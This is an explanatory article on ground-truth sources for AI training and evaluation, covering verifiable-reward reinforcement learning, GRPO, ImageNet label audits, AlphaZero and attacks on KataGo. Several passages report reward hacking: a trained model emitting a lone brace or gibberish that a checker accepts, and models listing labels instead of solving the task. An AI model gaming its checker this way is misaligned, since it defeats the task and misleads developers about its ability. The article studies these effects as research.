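# Ground-truth sources for training and checking AI models: labels, game rules, knowledge bases, proof checkers and executable tests

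## What counts as ground truth, and how a verdict trains a model

In machine learning, ground truth is the fact against which people judge a model's output, such as which animal a photograph shows, whether a number solves an equation, or whether a program does what its user wanted. Computers have no direct access to such facts, so developers give them a ground-truth source, which is a record or procedure that supplies verdicts in place of the facts themselves. Examples include a file of annotators' labels, the rules of chess, a database of facts about the world, and a set of tests that run a program and compare its outputs with the expected ones.

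Developers use verdicts to measure a model, for example by counting how many benchmark questions it answers correctly, and increasingly to train it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model attempts a problem many times, an automatic checker examines each attempt, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely. What the model can learn therefore depends on what an attempt must do to be accepted. Most open reasoning models now rely on this method, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors.

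### The truth, the record, the checker and the specification

Suppose pens cost £2 for three, and a school problem is to find the cost of twelve. The truth is £8, whether or not anyone has written it down. The record is the entry in the answer key, which is "8" unless someone mistyped it. The checker is the program or person that compares an output with the source and returns a verdict. Here it might be a few lines of code that compare the last number in a response with the key. The specification states precisely what the checker has to establish, here that the last number in the response equals the stored number.

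On an easy problem all of these agree, so people treat them as the same thing. But a typo in the answer key makes the record false even when the checker works perfectly. A response that ends "eight pounds" is true and matches the record in meaning, but the code rejects it because it has no digit. A response that multiplies the wrong quantities and gets 8 by luck fully meets the specification. Gupta and Joshi point out that passing this response is a mistake if the developer wants the reward to reflect valid reasoning, but not if only the final answer matters.

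The survey traces training errors to wrong or incomplete references, to how software extracts answers and configures the comparison, and to faults in the checker. It also includes access, which is not a factor in the pen problem. A model that can edit the test files can turn a fail into a pass without changing the program being tested.

### Wrong verdicts, missing verdicts and one-sided checks

Write $r^*$ for the true correctness of an attempt (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and $r$ for the verdict. A false acceptance is a wrong output that the checker passes. A false rejection is a correct output that it fails. Many papers call the checker a "verifier" and speak of false positives and false negatives. The two rates are

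$$\rho^{+} = P(r=1 \mid r^*=0), \qquad \rho^{-} = P(r=0 \mid r^*=1).$$

Neither rate registers the questions on which a source has nothing to offer. Coverage is the share of the questions of interest on which a source can give any verdict. A key to 10,000 mathematics problems is silent on the next one, and no test suite settles whether an essay is any good. (Work on models that may decline to answer, such as Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, uses "coverage" for the share of questions that the model chooses to answer, which is a different quantity.)

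Some checks can prove an answer wrong but not right. If a sorting program returns 3, 1, 2 for a test input, it is wrong. If it sorts every list in the test file correctly, it may still fail on an empty list. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call this one-sided verifiability: a failure proves an error, provided the test's expected output is correct, while a pass means only that the check found none. They measured the asymmetry on attempts by Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, using ground-truth labels that they kept out of training.

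| Problem set | Check | Share of wrong attempts that the check rejects | Share of accepted attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | public tests | 91.3% | 20.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | public tests | 89.2% | 24.0% |
| TACO (programming) | public tests | 87.9% | 64.5% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | format and constraint checks | 34.8% | 73.0% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | the model looks for errors | 12.5% | 46.3% |

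The public tests for CodeContests and TACO catch similar shares of the wrong programs, but an accepted TACO program is three times as likely to be wrong as an accepted CodeContests program, because TACO's problems are harder. By Bayes' rule, the figures imply that about 25% of the model's CodeContests attempts were right, compared with only about 6% of its TACO attempts. Out of 1,000 TACO attempts, then, about 62 right programs pass, along with about 113 of the 938 wrong ones. How far to trust a pass therefore depends on how often the model is right as well as on the checker's error rate.

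Matching answers against a key, by contrast, errs mostly by rejecting correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that more than 99% of the mathematical answers that rule-based matchers accepted were correct, but that the matchers rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, mostly because the answers came in an unexpected form.

### Copying a stored answer, or scoring an attempt

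In supervised learning, the source stores an answer $y^*$ to a question $x$. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise $\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer. Image classifiers learn from labels in this way. If a label is wrong, training raises the probability of the wrong answer just as readily.

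In RLVR the model writes its own attempt $y$ and the checker returns a reward $R(x,y)$. Luo and colleagues set out the standard result for the direction in which the parameters should move, which in the present notation is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ also appears in supervised learning, where it applies to the stored answer. Here it applies to whatever the model wrote, weighted by the verdict. The source therefore does not have to contain a good answer, as long as the checker can recognise one, and even a proof that nobody has written before can earn reward. A wrong label harms training every time it is used, whereas a flaw in a checker has no effect until the model writes something that triggers it. After that, each undeserved reward makes the model more likely to trigger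 the flaw again.

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for the later stages of training a language model. The usual objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[V(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $V(x,y)$ is 1 if the checker accepts the attempt and 0 otherwise. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, often the model as it stood before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The price matters even with an automatic checker. When the *Tulu 3* team lowered $\beta$, the model moved further from its starting point and its average score across benchmarks typically fell.

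### The group-normalised advantage

A reward of 1 carries little information on a question that the model always gets right. Many training runs therefore compare attempts at the same question with one another. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes $G$ attempts at a question (16 in that case), the checker scores them $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each attempt receives an advantage:

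$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The advantage then takes the place of the raw reward in the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(w_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(w_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)\right].$$

Here $w_i$ is the attempt's probability under the current parameters divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Clipping this ratio removes the gain from changing an attempt's probability too much based on a single batch.

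Suppose the model makes eight attempts and the checker accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25. For rewards of 0 and 1, with $k$ acceptances, the standard deviation reduces to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, a formula that *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) puts at the centre of its analysis. With two acceptances in eight it comes to $\sqrt{12}/8 \approx 0.433$. Each accepted attempt gets $(1-0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each rejected attempt gets $(0-0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The total is zero: two large pushes upwards balance six smaller pushes downwards. (Some software divides by the sample standard deviation, the version in the derivation in *SPPO* (2026), and would get +1.62 and −0.54.)

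This arithmetic does not use $r^*$. If one of the two accepted attempts is in fact wrong, it still receives +1.73, the same as the correct one. Accepting it also reduces what the correct attempt receives from +2.65 to +1.73.

If the checker accepts all eight attempts, or none, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. (The denominator is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to it.) This happens often. If a model solves a question one time in ten, all eight attempts get the same verdict with probability $0.9^8 + 0.1^8$, or about 43%. For a group of four, the probability is 66%. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports that 69% of the logged groups produced no gradient in a run that used groups of four and a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation. It proposes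 dropping the comparison and giving every accepted attempt +1 and every rejected one −1.

The cancellation limits the harm from errors in a ground-truth source. If an answer key has a wrong entry that the model never writes, the checker rejects every attempt, so the question is wasted but the model learns nothing false from it. A check so weak that it passes everything also has no effect on training. Under GRPO, a source does harm when it misjudges some attempts in a group and not others. The +1 and −1 rule removes this protection.

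### Rewards from preferences

The older source of reward for language models is a model of human preferences. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to score the preferred response higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, that score replaces $V(x,y)$ in the objective above, and the rest of the objective can stay the same.

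A reward model can score any text, but the score estimates which response annotators would prefer, and annotators can prefer a fluent falsehood. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) accordingly uses rules for mathematics problems with a definite result and programming problems with test cases, and a reward model for tasks such as creative writing. *DeepSeek-R1* keeps this division. For its helpfulness reward, the team assembled 66,000 pairs of responses and had another language model judge each pair four times, with the order of the responses shuffled, so human preference entered indirectly.

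The team used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer risked reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by satisfying the checker without doing the intended task. For the same reason, the team did not use neural reward models for reasoning problems.

### Why a good test can be a bad target

A checker's errors matter more in training than in testing. In a test, the model's answers haven't been shaped to suit the checker, so a checker that errs on 1% of them shifts the score by about a point at most. A flaw that one attempt in 100,000 hits by accident will almost certainly never show in a benchmark of 500 questions. But the run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, scored 512 attempts at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. In a run of that length, the flaw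 would come up about 53 times by chance alone, and most hits would earn a positive advantage, making later hits more likely.

Huang and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on mathematics. Their checker combined a rule-based matcher with a small language model that reviewed only the answers the matcher rejected. Fine-tuning the small model for this job improved its results on a fixed set of responses. It accepted 62% of the correct responses, up from 49%, and 73% of the responses it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But after about 450 training iterations with the fine-tuned checker, the reward rose sharply, and the score from GPT-4o, a language model used as an independent judge, then fell steeply. The model being trained had begun producing outputs such as a lone "{" or a long run of gibberish, which the checker accepted. Training with the original checker,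 before fine-tuning, produced a model that averaged 57.3 on six benchmarks, compared with 55.6 for the fine-tuned checker, even though the original had done worse on the fixed set.

The figures from the fixed set were accurate, but they described responses that models had written with no reward for fooling this checker, and such responses don't include a lone brace. The earlier checker was also unsound. When the researchers fed it empty symbols directly, it accepted 23.6% of them. They suspect that the model in training was too weak to exploit the gap. If so, a ground-truth source that works in one training run may fail in the next, with a stronger model.

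Selection can produce the effect without any change to a model's parameters. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) drew random short programs and kept whichever one a checker scored highest. They compared a checker that ran the programs with a simple statistical model that guessed their quality from surface features. With 2,048 candidates to choose from, the checker that ran them picked programs with an average true score of 0.83. The true score of the statistical model's picks peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, while the scores it awarded kept rising. The higher a program is in a checker's ranking, the more of its score comes from the checker's own error. This is a toy experiment in a position paper, and in a richer set of programs the true score of the statistical model's picks levelled off instead of collapsing. In both sets, the picks of the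 checker that ran the programs kept improving as the number of candidates grew.

A model can exploit an exact checker if the checker's specification doesn't capture the intended task. A compiler, for example, can be right about every line of a program that does the wrong job. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark that asks models to work out a general rule but checks only the labels they predict. Models trained on it learned to list the labels one by one, in one model's case on up to 74% of the hard tasks, and the checker made no mistake by its own specification. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a reward anchored to ground truth "effectively eliminates the risk of reward hacking", since no model can trick a compiler or a proof checker, but this argument conflates the specification with the truth.

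It helps to keep a better source of ground truth out of training and use it only for checking. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model against deliberately weakened checkers, while an exact checker scored every attempt without influencing the training. This showed the gap between reward and truth at each step. A held-out source can still test the model after scores from the training source have become unreliable.

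The sources in the following sections establish different things. A label in the image collection ImageNet shows that annotators agreed on a name for what is in a picture. A game result shows that the moves led to a position that the rules count as won. A statement in the knowledge base Wikidata shows that someone recorded that value for that property. A match with a reference answer or text shows that the output agrees with what the reference's writer put down. An accepted formal proof shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, and a passing test suite shows that the program behaved as expected on the tested inputs.

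## ImageNet: labels assigned by people

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into named categories. Researchers have long used it to train and compare programs that recognise objects. Most use a subset called ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 categories and one label per image. The labels of its official test set are not public, so researchers report results on its 50,000 validation images, and "test set" below means those images. The usual score, top-1 accuracy, is the share of images on which a model's first guess matches the label.

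### Search results and crowd votes

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) took its categories from WordNet, an English database that groups synonyms into concepts and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy (a husky is a working dog, which is a dog). The researchers queried image search engines with each concept's synonyms, added words from the parent concept ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet"), and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave more than 10,000 candidate images per concept on average. Typically only about one search result in ten shows the right concept, so people had to sort the images.

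Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, sorted the images. Each worker saw a set of candidate images with the definition of one category and marked those that contained such an object, whatever else was in the picture. Several workers voted on each image, with the number depending on the category. At least ten people voted on each image in an initial sample, and the team used their votes to estimate the probability that an image belonged in the category, given the votes it had so far. With two yes votes and no "no" votes, the probability was 0.97 for "cat" but only 0.83 for "Burmese cat", so an image of a Burmese cat needed more votes to be accepted.

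A label therefore means that enough people answered yes to a question such as "Is there a Burmese cat in this picture?" The category in the question came from the search query, and nobody asked them what the picture mainly showed or whether another category fitted better.

A separate group of people checked 80 categories by this standard and found that, on average, 99.7% of the images were labeled correctly. Later auditors found far lower accuracy, partly because they examined different images and partly because they asked harder questions.

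### Rebuilding the test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated ImageNet's procedure to get 10,000 new test images. They took images from Flickr that were uploaded in the same period as the originals, gave at least ten workers the original kind of task, and removed mislabelled images by hand. Every model did worse on the new images, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best fell from 83% to 72%. The order of the models hardly changed, and a lead of one point on the old images became about 1.1 points on the new ones. The newer models did not lose the most, as they should have if years of tuning to the old test set had inflated the scores.

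The researchers suspected that the workers' votes affected the results. For each image, they computed a selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it for its category, and they built three versions of the new test set using different rules for selecting images.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies estimated for the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
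| Any image with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-selected images in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The 14-point gap between the top and bottom rows is about as large as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding the oldest design. So even when every label is right, the score depends heavily on how much agreement the dataset's builders required.

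Researchers still disagree about what caused the drop. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) credits later work with tracing it to a statistical bias that the replication introduced by accident. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes it to images with several valid labels, and neither explanation requires any label to be wrong.

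### Offering several labels at once

Beyer and colleagues relabeled the existing images by asking people to consider several possible labels for an image instead of one. "Passenger car" seems to fit one photograph, for example, until the person labeling it sees that "school bus" is also an option. To choose models that would propose the labels, the researchers started with 19, had five experts label 256 images as a standard, and found six models whose combined proposals included 97% of the experts' labels. If all six agreed with an image's old label, the researchers kept it without human review. For the other 24,889 images, five people said whether each proposed label was present, and a statistical model combined their answers while allowing for how often each person erred. The resulting label set, ReaL, has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The remaining 3,163 images have no label.

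Graded against ReaL, the original labels score 90.02%. Two models scored higher, at 90.55% and 90.54%, so people endorsed these models' guesses slightly more often than the original labels. ReaL can still miss errors in the original labels. About half the images were never shown to a human rater because six models agreed with the original label, and models trained on ImageNet's labels may well share its mistakes.

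### Confident learning

Having people recheck every image is expensive. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used a model to choose which labels to recheck in ten test sets of images, text and audio. Their method, confident learning (from *Confident Learning*, 2019), estimates how often examples with one label really belong to another class.

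It needs a model's predicted probabilities for each example, from a model that did not train on that example and so cannot have memorised its label. The first step sets a threshold for each class $j$, equal to the average probability that the model gives to $j$ on the examples labelled $j$:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}(j \mid x),$$

where $X_j$ is the set of examples labelled $j$. The next step counts, for every pair of classes, the examples labelled $i$ whose probability for $j$ reaches $t_j$. (An example that reaches several thresholds counts towards its most probable class.) Here is an invented set of eight images with two classes:

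| Image | Label | Probability of tiger | Probability of cheetah | Looks confidently like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | tiger | 0.95 | 0.05 | tiger |
| B | tiger | 0.90 | 0.10 | tiger |
| C | tiger | 0.85 | 0.15 | tiger |
| D | tiger | 0.30 | 0.70 | cheetah |
| E | cheetah | 0.10 | 0.90 | cheetah |
| F | cheetah | 0.25 | 0.75 | cheetah |
| G | cheetah | 0.30 | 0.70 | cheetah |
| H | cheetah | 0.65 | 0.35 | neither |

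The threshold for tiger is 0.75, the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30. For cheetah it is 0.675. Image D is labelled "tiger", but its cheetah probability is above the cheetah threshold, so it counts as a likely error. The model's prediction for H also differs from the label, but its tiger probability of 0.65 is below the average for tigers, so H counts towards neither class. Flagging every image whose prediction differs from its label would have included both D and H.

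The counts are then 3 and 1 for the images labelled tiger, and 0 and 3 for those labelled cheetah. The method scales each row to sum to the number of images with that label, giving 3 and 1, and 0 and 4, then divides by the total of eight. The off-diagonal share, 1/8, is the estimated error rate, so the method selects one image for human review. It ranks the images by margin, which is the probability of the given label minus that of the most probable alternative. D has the lowest margin, −0.40, compared with −0.30 for H, and goes to the reviewers.

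All this assumes that the chance of a mislabel depends only on the true class. That is reasonable when people confuse tigers with cheetahs more often than with CD players, but it does not account for blurred or badly cropped photographs that anyone would get wrong. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors flagged by confident learning in CIFAR-10, a set of small images, did not closely match those that people recognised.

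On ImageNet, the method flagged 5,440 images, and five workers reviewed each. In 2,524 cases a majority agreed with the original label, so nearly half the flags were false alarms. The paper's estimate of about 6% label errors for ImageNet comes from the other 2,916 images. Its estimates for the ten test sets range from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles, and average at least 3.3%.

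Confident learning also missed many errors. Experts who spent 67 seconds per image, compared with the workers' five, found problems with 16% of a sample that it had not flagged. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that ImageNet's true error rate was closer to 20%.

### Mistakes, multiple objects and disputed categories

How alarming the 20% figure is depends on what counts as an error. The experts could answer that an image matched the given label, the model's alternative, both or neither, and the paper counts "both" as an error. Weighting their answers by the numbers of flagged and unflagged images gives an error rate of about 19%. Half of those errors are images that show both objects, so the original label is correct but incomplete. The other half, about 9% of all images, have a wrong label.

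The most thorough audit so far gives a similar figure. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven annotators and had them relabel the whole test set from scratch, working through related categories together and drawing a box around each object. Sorting the 50,000 images by what the annotators found gives this:

| Finding | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
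| The old label is the only right one | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| The old label is right, and so are others | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| The old label is wrong, and exactly one other is right | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| The old label is wrong, and several others are right | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| Nothing in the image belongs to any of the 1,000 categories | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last three rows add up to the paper's headline error rate of about 12%. Only the 2,763 images in the middle row have one definite correction. One shows a snake labeled "Saharan horned viper". The annotators traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and the snake is a sidewinder, a different species that looks nearly identical to a non-expert.

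Some images need several labels, and how many to list is partly a matter of choice. For example, a photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a phone and a window shade. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object, but the labels then depended on how far each annotator zoomed in, so the team then asked only for what stands out at first viewing. They count 33% of images as having several labels. Earlier relabelling projects, which used different instructions, put the share between 11% and 22%.

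The harder cases are disputes about the category itself. The "tiger cat" category contains striped tabbies, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. WordNet defines "ear" as a spike of grain, but nearly all the pictures are of corn. People also disagree about whether a toy gun is a gun. More votes won't settle these disputes, since they only measure more precisely how people are split. Some datasets, such as a version of CIFAR-10 called CIFAR-10H, record the share of people who chose each class. Volkov and colleagues generally preferred to rename a category to fit its pictures, which makes many "wrong" labels right without anyone rechecking the images. A team that kept WordNet's definitions would publish a different error rate for the same photographs, and it would be hard to say which team was mistaken.

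The new labels have acknowledged weaknesses. All the annotators have a European background, none is an expert on wildlife, and a second round of checking is still under way. The annotators could also see suggestions from models, which may have swayed them. But the suggestions also helped. When the language model GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators on a set of difficult images, they accepted its answer about half the time. An earlier partial relabelling, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), left out most wildlife as too hard to annotate.

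### Why more data helps training but not a test

People often argue, with some justification, that label errors matter little because neural networks trained on large datasets tolerate them. If a few pictures of tigers are labeled "cheetah", the many correctly labeled ones push the model's parameters in the opposite direction and usually outweigh the errors.

Even in training, label errors are tolerable only up to a point. Beyer and colleagues removed the roughly 10% of training images whose labels disagreed with a strong model's predictions, then trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, for 900 passes over the data. Its accuracy on the original test labels rose from 75.9% to 77.4%. Without the cleaning, increasing training from 90 to 900 passes lowered its accuracy on the ReaL labels from 82.5% to 81.6%, presumably because the model had more time to learn the errors.

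In a test, nothing outvotes a wrong label. Let $e$ be the share of mislabelled images, $a$ the model's accuracy on the correctly labelled ones, and $b$ the share of mislabelled images on which it repeats the wrong label. The measured accuracy is

$$\tilde{A} = (1-e)\,a + e\,b.$$

A perfect model has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so it scores 94% when 6% of labels are wrong. With the same labels, a model that gets 95% of the correctly labelled images right and repeats 10% of the mistakes scores 89.9%. A model that gets only 94.5% right but repeats 30% of the mistakes scores higher, at 90.6%. A test set ten times as large would shrink the random sampling error but not this gap, since neither $e$ nor $b$ depends on the number of images. Labelling errors can change the ranking in this way when they follow a pattern that a model can learn. If the errors were random, $b$ would be tiny for every model and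 the ranking would mostly stay the same.

Models learn which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to store. Most pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. According to Beyer and colleagues, a model that recognised every object and picked one of the correct labels at random would match the stored label about 30% of the time. Two leading models of 2020 matched it 71% of the time.

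Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 models on the 1,428 images for which workers had agreed on a replacement label. The model that did best on the old labels fell to 29th on the new ones, and the one that did worst rose to first. I would not rely too heavily on this result.

On these images, a prediction that matches the old label cannot match the new one, so some reversal in the ranking is guaranteed. The new labels were also predictions from a ResNet-50, which favours that model and similar ones, such as the smaller ResNet-18, the model that rose to first place. The ranking hardly changed across the whole corrected test set.

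The 2026 labels allow a comparison that doesn't depend on one model's guesses. On images where the old label is the only right one, EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, gets 96.9% and the general-purpose GPT-5.4 gets 80.9%. On the 2,763 images with a wrong old label and one right answer, EVA-02 gets 35.6% and GPT-5.4 gets 46.1%. Over the whole set, the new labels raise GPT-5.4's accuracy by 5.1 points and EVA-02's by 0.05, so the old labels exaggerated EVA-02's lead, though it is still well ahead.

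Label errors are far more common among images that researchers select for difficulty. Suppose 6% of labels are wrong and a model names the right object 95% of the time. It will "fail" on about 4.7% of all images because it made a mistake and on about 5.7% because the label is wrong, so label errors cause more than half of its failures. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) audits ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of 10,980 images that models tend to get wrong, and estimates that 36% of the labels are wrong, or 44% after allowing for errors that the audit's judges miss. The second estimate could be anywhere from 36% to 59%.

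### Labelled images as rewards

Such labels now also serve as rewards. *Visual-RFT* (2025) applied GRPO, the group-based method described earlier, to models that take both images and text, using simple rules to compare each attempt with stored classes and boxes. The usual measure for boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and labelled boxes divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and the prediction is 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 square pixels and cover 12,000 in total, so the IoU is 0.67.

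In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026), a model revises its box over several steps, and the reward is the IoU of the final box plus up to 0.1 for writing boxes in a readable format. An earlier reward with six components made training unstable because the components partly cancelled one another.

Bounding boxes reflect their annotators' habits. Suppose an object is 100 pixels square and the annotator left a 10-pixel margin on every side. A perfectly tight box then gets an IoU of 10,000/14,400, or 0.69, while a box that copies the margin gets 1. GRPO gives the copying attempt the higher advantage, so the model learns to include the margin. *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models* (2025) uses a cut-off at 0.5 for its detection reward, which would treat both boxes alike but would also fail to distinguish a good box from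 a passable one.

For classification, the same work bases the reward on the overlap between the classes the model names and those in the label. This suits images with several objects if the label lists them all. If an image shows a desktop computer and a monitor but the label is only "desktop computer", a model that answers "desktop computer, monitor" matches one class out of two and loses half the reward for correctly naming the monitor.

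Labels can also record that an object is absent. *GenSeg-R1* (2026) trains a model to outline the object a phrase describes, and includes phrases that match nothing in the picture. The model receives a reward for answering that there is no target and a penalty for drawing a box anyway. Without these phrases, a model that always draws a box would never lose reward for it.

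## AlphaZero and KataGo: the rules of a game

People can disagree about whether a toy gun is a gun, but the rules of chess define checkmate and make it a win. Because the rules determine the correct result, once they are fixed, a program that applies them correctly can't mislabel the outcome of a game. Programmers can still code the rules incorrectly, and Go has several rule sets that can score the same board differently.

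### AlphaZero's training loop

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used such verdicts to train AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without studying any human games. For each game, a neural network with parameters $\theta$ takes a position $s$ and outputs a list of probabilities $\mathbf{p}$, one for each possible move, and a number $v$ between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end for the player to move.

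Before each move, the program runs a tree search. It repeatedly plays out lines of moves from the current position, favouring moves with a high probability in $\mathbf{p}$, good values so far, or few visits. When a line reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search adds that estimate to the averages of the moves that led there. Each move's share of the visits becomes its probability in a second list, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which is usually better than $\mathbf{p}$ because the search looks ahead. The program picks its move from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, then does the same for the other side.

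When the game ends, the rules supply the result $z$: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises the network for predicting the wrong result. The second, short for $-\sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$ over all moves $a$, penalises it for giving probabilities that differ from those of the search. The last sums the squares of all the parameters, and the constant $c$ sets how strongly training discourages large ones.

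Suppose a position has three legal moves. The network gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and predicts $v = 0.2$. The search then gives them 70%, 20% and 10% of its visits, and the player goes on to win. The first term is $(1-0.2)^2 = 0.64$. The second is 0.99, and would fall to 0.80 if the network's probabilities matched the search's visit percentages exactly. After the update, the network plays new games against itself with slightly better predictions, which make the next searches slightly better too.

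AlphaZero started from random play and trained for 700,000 steps on batches of 4,096 positions. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after four hours of training. The fully trained version played Stockfish in a 100-game match, winning 28 games and drawing the other 72.

### Which moves won the game?

The result applies to the whole game, but training labels every position with it. If White gives away her queen on move 30, and Black gives away his on move 31 and loses, training still labels the position after White's blunder as a win for White. This is an example of the credit assignment problem, which is that even a correct final result doesn't show which decisions in a long sequence were good.

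Averaging game results helps, but slowly. If one move leads to a win in 52% of games and another in 50%, with no draws, the gap reaches two standard errors only after about 5,000 games with each move. Search avoids this by comparing moves within a single position, using the network's estimates of the positions they lead to. This is why AlphaZero's training uses $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ as well as $z$.

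But $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ isn't ground truth, because it rests on the network's own value estimates except where the search reaches the end of a game. If those estimates are badly wrong for some kind of position, the search can recommend bad moves there, and training teaches the network to copy them. Only game results can correct the error, and only if self-play produces games in which it affects the result.

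### Endgame tablebases

Endgame tablebases provide an exact way to judge single moves in chess, but only near the end of the game. A tablebase lists every position with a given small set of pieces, along with its result if both sides play perfectly. A move that turns a listed win into a draw is a mistake, regardless of who wins the game.

Programs build these tables backwards. They first mark every checkmate as a loss for the player to move. They then mark a position as a win if any move leads to a loss for the opponent, and as a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent. They repeat this until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so programs have to build the smaller tables first.

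Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces, counting the kings, but a full board has 32. Each extra piece can stand on any of more than 50 empty squares, so the tables grow enormously. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of chess positions at about $10^{47}$. A table with one bit per position would fill about $10^{33}$ disks of 10 terabytes each. Proving the result of the opening position might require far fewer positions, but nobody expects such a proof soon.

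The rules therefore determine the result of any finished game, but not which of its moves were good. A tablebase can be used to check moves, but it covers almost none of the positions that players face.

### Beating KataGo by playing badly

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat it. Each opponent played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side's moves. It could query KataGo's network during its search but could not see the network's parameters.

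The first successful attack exploited the scoring rules. The attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It secured a small corner and scattered stones through KataGo's much larger area. KataGo then passed, and the attacker ended the game by passing too. Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were lost and remove them. Under the computer rules that KataGo had trained on, the stones stayed, so KataGo got no points for the area around them. The result was correct under those rules, although most people would say that KataGo had the better position.

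The researchers blocked this trick by preventing KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result, then trained a new attacker. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers that estimate only one move before the capture.

More search makes the ring attack less successful but doesn't stop it. Go researchers measure search in visits per move, and KataGo is already superhuman at around 64. The attack won 97% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million, although the second figure comes from only 50 games.

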